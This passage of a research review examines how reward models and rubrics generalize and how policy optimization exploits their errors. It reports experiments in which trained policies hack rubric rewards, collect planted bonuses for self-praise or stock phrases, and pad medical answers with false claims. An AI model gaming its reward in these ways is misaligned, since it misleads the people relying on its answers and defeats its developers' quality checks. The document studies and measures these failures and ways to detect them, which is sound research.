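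The theorem guarantees that, after enough training, the explicit model ranks a new pair correctly if the *max-margin separator* does. This separator is the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. In the two-number example, this direction is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which gives the paraphrase at $(0.9, 0.1)$ a score of 0.4 and a paraphrase of the rejected response at $(0.1, 0.9)$ a score of −0.4. So the explicit model generalizes to new wording only to the extent that pretraining has already put responses with the same meaning close together.

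### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In the simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: never"). Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same four small language models, this time training all the parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, as in "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models ranked them correctly 100 percent of the time and the implicit models about 2 percent.

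That is much worse than the 50 percent in the theorem, which covers only responses that share no tokens with the training data. The implicit models had learned to make the disagreeing training responses less probable, and half of those start with "My", as do the agreeing paraphrases. This overlap may explain part of the result.

Pretraining also contributed a lot to the explicit models' success. Before any reward training, the max-margin separator computed from the original responses correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs in the chat-tuned language models and about 97 percent in the others.

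A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 pairs of general chat responses and another from 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. For math, they used a second math benchmark as the test of new wording. These are the average accuracies in percent:

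| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Second math benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models did better on new wording, as the theory predicts, but they lost this advantage on new subjects, where the chat-trained explicit models did much worse than the implicit ones. The math-trained models are nearly tied in the last row, but on code the implicit ones scored 74.0 and the explicit ones 60.4. Both kinds of math-trained model did slightly worse than chance on every version of the chat data.

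The second math benchmark was also one of the new subjects used to test the chat-trained models. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 73.7 on it and the explicit models scored 51.3. After training on math, the implicit models scored 51.5 and the explicit models scored 98.8. With the same base models and test, changing the training data reversed the ranking of the formats. Neither format should therefore be called better off-distribution without specifying what it was trained on and how the new text differs.

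Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects, but they test other explanations for the gap on new wording. The most popular is that an implicit model's task is harder, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means making the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one.

They prove that this need not limit the implicit model. The model can learn to separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of $\delta$ while its probability of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if the starting model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts and the margin equals $\beta$, the trained model can recognize correct answers while still producing fewer than three per billion attempts.

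They then trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. On new networks of ten points, the implicit models told valid from invalid routes 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit models 98.0 percent. The implicit models never produced a valid route when asked to write one. Two smaller differences between the formats did not explain the gap either. It remained when an explicit model used the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last, and when an implicit model did not use $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

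### The same learner over different representations

If an explicit model depends on where pretraining has placed responses, changing the representations should change what it learns from the same feedback. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this with a much simpler learner. It had to learn how people rate 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". It received feedback on 25 of them, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

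The learner predicts the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions it has already tried. In a simplified case from their analysis, it has tried two actions with ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, the similarity between those two is $p$, and the new action has similarity $c$ to each of them. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + p}$$

Suppose the two actions are thefts, each rated −1, and $p$ is 0.5. The learner then predicts −0.8 for a third kind of theft with $c = 0.6$. If the representation doesn't capture the resemblance and $c$ is only 0.1, the prediction is −0.13, and at $c = 0$ it is 0, the learner's default. A learner with poor representations therefore gives the new theft a value close to the default, which is what a table would give an action whose row is empty.

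Wynn and colleagues kept the learning method, the actions and the ratings fixed, and took the similarities between actions from different language models. They also asked people how similar the actions were. The more closely a model's similarities matched the human ones, the better the learner did on unseen actions. For ratings of morality, the rank correlation between that match and the average reward was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when they measured the match only on pairs of one action from training and one unseen action, whose similarities the formula uses to generalize. The correlation was positive for nine of the ten qualities they tested, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult.

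In a further test, the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities toward the human ones, and every model's performance improved. This makes it less likely that models with more human-like similarities perform better only because they are better models in other ways.

The right representation depends on the values to be learned. In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in the description. During the learning phase, similarities based on length gave an average of 80.4 points, and human similarities gave 70.2. When the reward was morality, length-based similarities gave 44.1 and human ones gave 80.0. The stored scores had the same format throughout, and the differences came from the underlying representations. The study used only 50 actions and raters from the United States, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a full reward model.

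### Scores and verdicts in words

Explicit and implicit reward models are both *scalar*, meaning they calculate a number directly. A *generative* reward model writes its judgment as text, often after some reasoning, which makes it more like an interpreter of written values. The simplest version prompts the language model with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

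Razin and colleagues trained this version on the same data and base models as the others, but with a different training objective and no written reasoning. Its results were close to those of the explicit models, so putting the question in words made little difference when the model did not reason before answering. After chat training, it scored 71.4 percent on similar chat, 66.6 on reworded chat, and 61.6 on math and code. After math training, it scored 91.8 on the second math benchmark and 56.3 on new subjects, against 98.8 and 50.5 for the explicit models. Their analysis implies this similarity, because the reward again depends mainly on the hidden representation of the whole response and not on which tokens it contains.

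Comparisons between scalar models and generative models that do reason are much less controlled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared them on seven benchmarks of human preference. Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7 and 68.7 percent, higher than three generative models with 7 billion, which averaged between 57.6 and 63.4. Generative models gained more from size, improving by roughly 10 to 13 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The best of them reached 73.0 percent, compared with 71.8 for a scalar model with 70 billion parameters.

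The scalar and generative models differed in both base model and data. The scalar models started from Llama and the generative ones from Qwen, and the large scalar model was not a bigger version of one of the small ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the Qwen-based language models as judges before any reward training, and their average rose from 52.1 percent at 7 billion parameters to 66.7 percent at 32 billion. That 14.6-point gain is larger than that of any of the trained generative models. Much of the generative format's improvement with scale therefore seems to have come from a better base model, and a scalar model built on the same base might also have improved.

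A written judgment shows people the stated reasons for a verdict. Wang and colleagues checked those reasons by comparing them with critiques that people had written of the same responses. When the model picked the right response, its critique was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge comparing two answers about the French Revolution praised the better one's structure and called both accurate, although the worse one contained historical errors. An automated comparison like this will sometimes penalize a sound reason that the human critiques left out. Even so, a judge that is right for the wrong reason may well be wrong on an unfamiliar pair where that reason favors the worse answer, such as when the better-structured answer is full of errors.

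The researchers then rewarded a model for matching the human critiques as well as for choosing the right response. Its average score rose from 61.6 to 63.4 percent, and it improved on all seven benchmarks. Both runs used the same base model and preference pairs, but the human critiques supplied extra information, so the result doesn't show that format caused the gain.

### Reward models that take a principle as input

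A scalar model can also take written values as input. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to judge, yes or no, whether a response satisfies a given principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The user can change the principle without retraining, which an ordinary scalar reward model does not allow.

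The researchers took the principles from people's written comments on responses. A language model turned each comment into short principles, each with a yes or no, and had to quote the part of the comment that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if everyone who commented on the response had raised something similar, which cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. The remaining principles included 1,414 different wordings.

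The comparison model was an ordinary scalar model trained on the same prompts and responses, and apparently from the same base model, but with overall preferences as labels. The principle-conditioned model scored 83.6 percent against the scalar model's 78.5 on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, and 76.3 against 68.9 on JudgeBench, which concentrates on correctness. The scores were closer on a new benchmark of specific principles, such as avoiding repetition, where the principle-conditioned model scored 91.6 and the scalar model 89.5.

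The largest difference was on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. The ordinary model scored 64.2 on these pairs, and the principle-conditioned model scored 80.5. On the easy pairs, in which the better response has the more elaborate style, the ordinary model scored higher, 89.2 to 85.5. This pattern suggests that the ordinary model had learned to reward style.

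The comparison is confounded because the researchers gave the principle-conditioned model a principle suited to each category of test question, and the ordinary model never received that information. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, leaving about two thirds of the advantage on RM-Bench and about a quarter on JudgeBench. The model still scored 79.6 on the hard pairs, so its resistance to style came mostly from training on many separate principles rather than from receiving the right one at test time. A model trained on a single principle, "helpfulness", scored only 72.2 on those pairs.

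A generative version that reasoned before answering scored higher still on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, at 86.2 and 81.4 percent. But it scored 83.8 on the benchmark of specific principles, below all four scalar models in the comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about math and code give too much weight to correctness, even when the principle concerns something else. If so, the interpreter's earlier training partly overrode the written instruction. The generative model was built on a different base, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning either.

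Some generative judges also depended heavily on the order of the responses. One that compares responses side by side was right on 77.1 percent of JudgeBench pairs when the better response came first and 65.1 percent when it came second. Order can't affect a model that scores each response separately.

### Turning preferences into rubrics

The principles in that experiment came from written comments. Most preference data record only which response people preferred, so turning them into principles means guessing the reasons. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and had it write a rubric that would explain the choice. Each rubric contained hard rules taken from the prompt and more general principles about quality. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discarded rubrics that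 led it to choose the rejected response.

A wrong explanation can fit the data and pass this filter, as with "keep the plants healthy" and "warmer is better". For example, if the preferred response was both shorter and more accurate, "be concise" and "be accurate" would both pass.

To handle new cases, Liu and colleagues trained one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and another to judge with it. Both started from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Across ten tests of preference and instruction following, the pair averaged 70.1 percent. Qwen3 without this training, which also wrote rubrics and judged with them, averaged 57.7 percent. The base model and format were the same, so the 12.4-point gain came from training on the distilled rubrics and judgments. Other generative models with 7 billion parameters averaged between 53.8 and 61.7 percent, but they had different base models and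 training data. Liu and colleagues did not train a scalar model on the same pairs from the same base, so the results don't show whether putting the preferences into words helped.

One example shows where a rubric can help. A prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The trained rubric listed this limit as a hard rule, and the judge using it chose the response that complied. Two other judges preferred the longer response, which broke the limit, and one of them called both responses compliant.

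Rubrics also helped a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose average accuracy rose from 64.9 percent when it judged directly to 71.3 percent when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Most of the gain came from tests that required following precise instructions or staying on topic. On one test of precise instructions, accuracy rose from 13.2 to 42.5 percent, but on a set of ordinary chat responses it fell from 89.6 to 79.6 percent. Some of the overall improvement may come from information supplied by GPT-4.1 mini rather than from the use of rubrics itself.

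The approach produces written rubrics, but the preferences are stored in the parameters of the model that writes them, not in a fixed document. If that model writes the wrong criteria for an unfamiliar prompt, the judge will still apply them, though a person can read the criteria before the judge uses them.

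## Experiments that optimize a policy against a learned reward or a written rubric

Tests of ranking accuracy use responses that researchers chose in advance. When developers optimize a policy, the policy writes the responses, and the method favors those that score highest. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the harder developers optimize, the more overrated responses they get.

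### Why optimization finds errors

The simplest method is *best-of-N* selection, which draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the score that is being optimized. Suppose the greenhouse's starting policy again picks 40 degrees one time in a thousand and otherwise chooses evenly among 16, 18, 20 and 22. The straight line gives 40 degrees a score of 13, but suppose its true score is 0. The averages then change with N as follows:

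| Choices drawn | Average straight-line score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 1.5 |

Ten draws usually include 22 degrees and almost never include 40. A thousand draws include 40 degrees 63 percent of the time, and the straight line selects it whenever they do.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way. The straight line's error averages 0.013 points over the starting policy's choices, but about 12.4 points after the policy's probabilities are multiplied by $e^r$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* derives a related trade-off for a small neural network. Weakening the KL penalty lets the policy concentrate on high rewards but also magnifies the network's errors where rewards are high, so the paper's guarantee is best at an intermediate penalty.

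*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that random noise in the proxy reward would not by itself make the gold reward fall. The gold reward is the better measure that researchers use to check real quality. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then a response 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold reward. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a better response.

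The gold reward falls only if the relation between the proxy and gold rewards changes as the policy moves. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization can then produce answers far longer than is useful.

### The 2022 curves

Measuring this effect took more judgments than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

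The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-N curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

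Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N selection, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

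A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their formula also suggests that fresh labels would help. If developers retrain the proxy at $k$ evenly spaced points during optimization, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$.

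### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. They prove that the gain satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. $K$ is the divergence budget, the maximum KL divergence allowed from the starting policy. $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The logarithm is natural.

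The part with $K$ holds however good the policy's information is, because a policy with a small budget can't concentrate enough on the best responses. The part with $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a particular prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the most the policy can do is pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

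If $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$, and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the gain can be at most 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million. A hundred times as much data therefore raises this bound by only 37 percent.

The law also suggests a limit on how far to optimize. In this example, the data become the limiting factor once the divergence $K$ passes 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. In best-of-N selection, where the divergence is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, these values correspond to about 545 and 54,000 candidates. Optimizing past these points can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

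Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order when $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. With $p = 0.01$, that requires at least 80,000 comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, 3.26 is therefore only an upper bound, and the proof does not guarantee a gain of that order.

In the theory, the rewards of different responses are independent, as in a lookup table, so comparing two responses gives no information about a similar third response. Neural reward models do generalize between responses, so the law could easily have failed for them.

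Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward. In the setting where this curve fitted best, a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 percent and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. For the smallest models, though, the results do not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

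This does not mean that neural reward models behave like tables, because the test prompts did not appear in the training data. A literal table would have had no filled rows for them and gained nothing. The fits show how quickly extra comparisons help, but the two free constants, $a$ and $b$, can account for any gain from sharing parameters. Each fit also used only ten reward models. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, and a trained policy can drift further from the starting point.

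### Smaller models and longer answers

The law limits the gain but doesn't identify the errors that optimization exploits. One such error involves response length in implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more probable training has made it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using Direct Preference Optimization and two similar methods. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

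Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence budget grew, much as in the 2022 curves. With large budgets, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The implicit reward's ranking accuracy predicted these win rates poorly.

The researchers then measured how well a linear function of response length predicted the implicit reward on new prompts. Length predicted the reward much better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which it then extrapolates. Length also predicted the reward better when the divergence budget was small, so keeping a policy close to its starting point does not by itself prevent reliance on length. Correcting for length changed the win rates but did not stop overoptimization, which suggests that the models were exploiting other features too.

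Rafailov and colleagues also show how probability can end up on responses that never appeared in training. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one judgment that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the training objective only requires the trained policy to do so too. It is satisfied if each gets 50 percent, but also if each gets 1 percent and the unseen response C gets 98 percent. With a separate reward model, an undetermined score for C does harm only if a policy later trained against that model produces C. In these methods the reward and the policy are the same model, so training can shift probability to C directly.

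### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The conservative methods for simulated robots kept an agent close to actions in its data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea, called *pessimism*, to best-of-N selection. They subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each response's reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

$T(x,y)$ is the list of features that one layer of the reward model computes for a prompt and response. $P$ is a small network trained to predict those features on typical responses from the language model. Its predictions are worse on responses unlike these, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

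Yu and colleagues trained $P$ on responses to school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then tested three ways of choosing among up to 512 responses from a Llama model. Each cell gives the highest percent accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the percent accuracy at 512.

| Test problems | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
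| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Other reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The combination worked best on problems like those used to train $P$, but on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical-looking response worked best. Using the reward model's scores on those sets made the results worse, and adding the penalty only partly offset the harm.

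Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer very high even though it broke the required format, and the penalty moved it near the bottom. Typical responses follow the format, so the penalty may favor correct formatting as well as better reasoning. The penalty helped much less when $P$ learned to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. A larger $P$ that predicted the features more accurately did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it also predicted them well for strange responses.

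In a 2026 experiment, researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three strengths of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and measured its true accuracy on GSM8K. Reward hacking in this second stage did more damage to the versions trained with a stronger penalty in the first.

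The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied. Those responses stayed close to the reward models' training data, but the three reward models disagreed about them more, and further training exploited their errors faster. With only three penalty strengths, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six, so the finding is tentative. It suggests that a policy's closeness to the reward models' training data is a poor measure of how safely developers can optimize it later.

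### Optimizing against a rubric

A policy can also exploit the mistakes of a rubric's interpreter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the interpreter judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

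Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 3 to stating the right dose, 2 to mentioning side effects and −1 to making a false claim. A short, correct answer that leaves out side effects scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67. A longer answer that mentions side effects but also makes a false claim scores (3 + 2 + 0)/6 = 0.83. The interpreter applied the rubric correctly in both cases, so a better interpreter would not change the result.

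Mahmoud and colleagues separated mistakes by the interpreter, which they call the verifier, from gaps in the rubric. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak interpreter and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades had no effect on training.

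Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the training interpreter since the last check that all three panel models rejected. With the weak interpreter, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong interpreter, it stayed at 15–21 percent in medicine and 19–28 percent in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion didn't count as wrongly credited if even one panel model accepted it.

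Each pair of runs used the same policy, rubrics and training settings, so the difference came from the interpreter. Larger policies did not help, since with 14 or 32 billion parameters the share in medicine again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the weak interpreter lowered the policy's actual quality. The policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong interpreter was still improving at the end. Each setup had only one training run, so the results don't show how much of this difference came from chance variation in training.

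### How interpreters go wrong

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why each wrong credit happened, then grouped the descriptions. The 53,447 cases fell into three types of similar size:

- In 36.0 percent, the interpreter gave full credit for part of a requirement. An answer that recommends rest might pass a criterion that asks for rest and fluids.
- In 34.6 percent, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. An answer that calls an illness viral might pass a criterion that requires it to say antibiotics won't help.
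- In 29.4 percent, it matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak interpreter made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy produced more responses that triggered the same kinds of mistakes and did not seem to trigger new ones.

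Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak interpreter's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

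### When the rubric leaves something out

Even when trained with the strong interpreter, the medical policy beat the original model only when the panel judged with the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85 points), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). The responses had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

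The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check for truth or the absence of a fault carried 8.6 percent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, for the second.

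This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with more weight on faults. The judges without rubrics may also be biased. But language-model judges often favor long answers, so a length bias would have helped the trained policy.

Overall quality still fell less with the strong interpreter than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by about 1 point instead of about 2.3, and in science by 0.31 points instead of 1.65.

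### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of an interpreter's biases a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers choose the bias themselves. One language model grades each response against the rubric. Another checks for a feature unrelated to quality, and responses that have it get a bonus of 0.5. Researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

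They tried four features (certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format) on two datasets, training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters each time. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The time this took varied a lot:

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
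|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. A feature that often accompanies good responses gets reinforced along with them, before the policy has learned to use the feature on its own. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but this would help explain why optimization so often exploits length and thoroughness, which tend to accompany good responses.

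How fast hacking spread after that depended on how hard the feature was to produce. The format spread slowly, and the untrained model produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

Hacking also reduced measured ability. Training on the health data without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

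Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect hacking from training logs that did not reveal the planted bias. An agent that compared early and late responses found all six points where hacking began, with a total error of 120 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at each step, so no criterion counts toward the reward every time. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

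The runs without dropout reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward reported in 2022. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gold reward, on benchmarks that differed from the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical questions, the gold reward peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward rose to 72 percent.

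Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold reward over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Smaller models usually gained too, though the best dropout rate varied. For the smallest model, a rate of about 50 percent made no difference in medicine. Peak rewards were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. With dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold reward in science fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

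The reason may be that dropout adds more noise to gains that rest on a single criterion than to gains spread over several. Suppose two responses each score 4 points above the others, one through a single criterion worth 4 points and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout keeps each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore reinforces the broader improvement more steadily. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

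Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If two criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed them together, which improved the gold reward further in both subjects and at every model size.

In medicine, a dropout rate as high as 60 percent did slightly worse than no dropout. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses to a prompt differ most, also did slightly worse than no dropout, ending with a gold reward of 27.0 percent. It may have done worse because it put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

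### Comparing the two kinds of failure

Optimizing a policy against either a scalar reward or a rubric can raise real quality along with the proxy score at first, then lower it. Both often produce overly long responses, but for different reasons. A scalar reward model may extrapolate a trend in its data too far, while a rubric may reward each additional item mentioned and barely penalize padding or mistakes.

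The rubric's maximum score did not prevent hacking. In Yang and colleagues' largest medical run without dropout, the proxy reward on the training prompts averaged 98 percent of the maximum while the gold reward was below its peak.

Rubrics do make errors easier to locate. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which criteria the interpreter had wrongly credited and measure how much weight the rubrics gave to faults. A scalar score can't be broken down this way, so developers have to rely on general remedies, such as more comparisons, larger reward models, early stopping or a penalty for unfamiliar responses. Several of these, such as early stopping and a better underlying model, could also help with rubrics because they do not depend on how developers write the values down.

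None of these experiments compares a scalar reward with a rubric under the same optimization conditions. They use different gold measures, policies, training data and optimization methods, so the sizes of their declines aren't comparable. Viswanathan and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper, cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, that checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models. To attribute such an advantage to the format, researchers would have to use the same pretrained model and human judgments for both kinds of reward, optimize the same policy against each by the same method, and have people who had seen neither the scores nor the rubrics judge the results.

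## Training experiments that change only the written account of the values

Several recent experiments keep the language model, the format and the demonstrated behavior fixed, and change only the words that accompany the demonstrations. The equivalent for the grower would be to train two copies of a network on the same four scores, after first training one on essays about keeping plants healthy and the other on essays about the merits of warmth. If the copies then gave 40 degrees different scores, the essays must be the reason.

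### Teaching the specification before the behavior

Developers who have written a constitution, also called a model spec, usually teach it by *alignment fine-tuning*, training the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document prescribes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this training often generalizes badly because the conversations fit many principles besides the intended ones.

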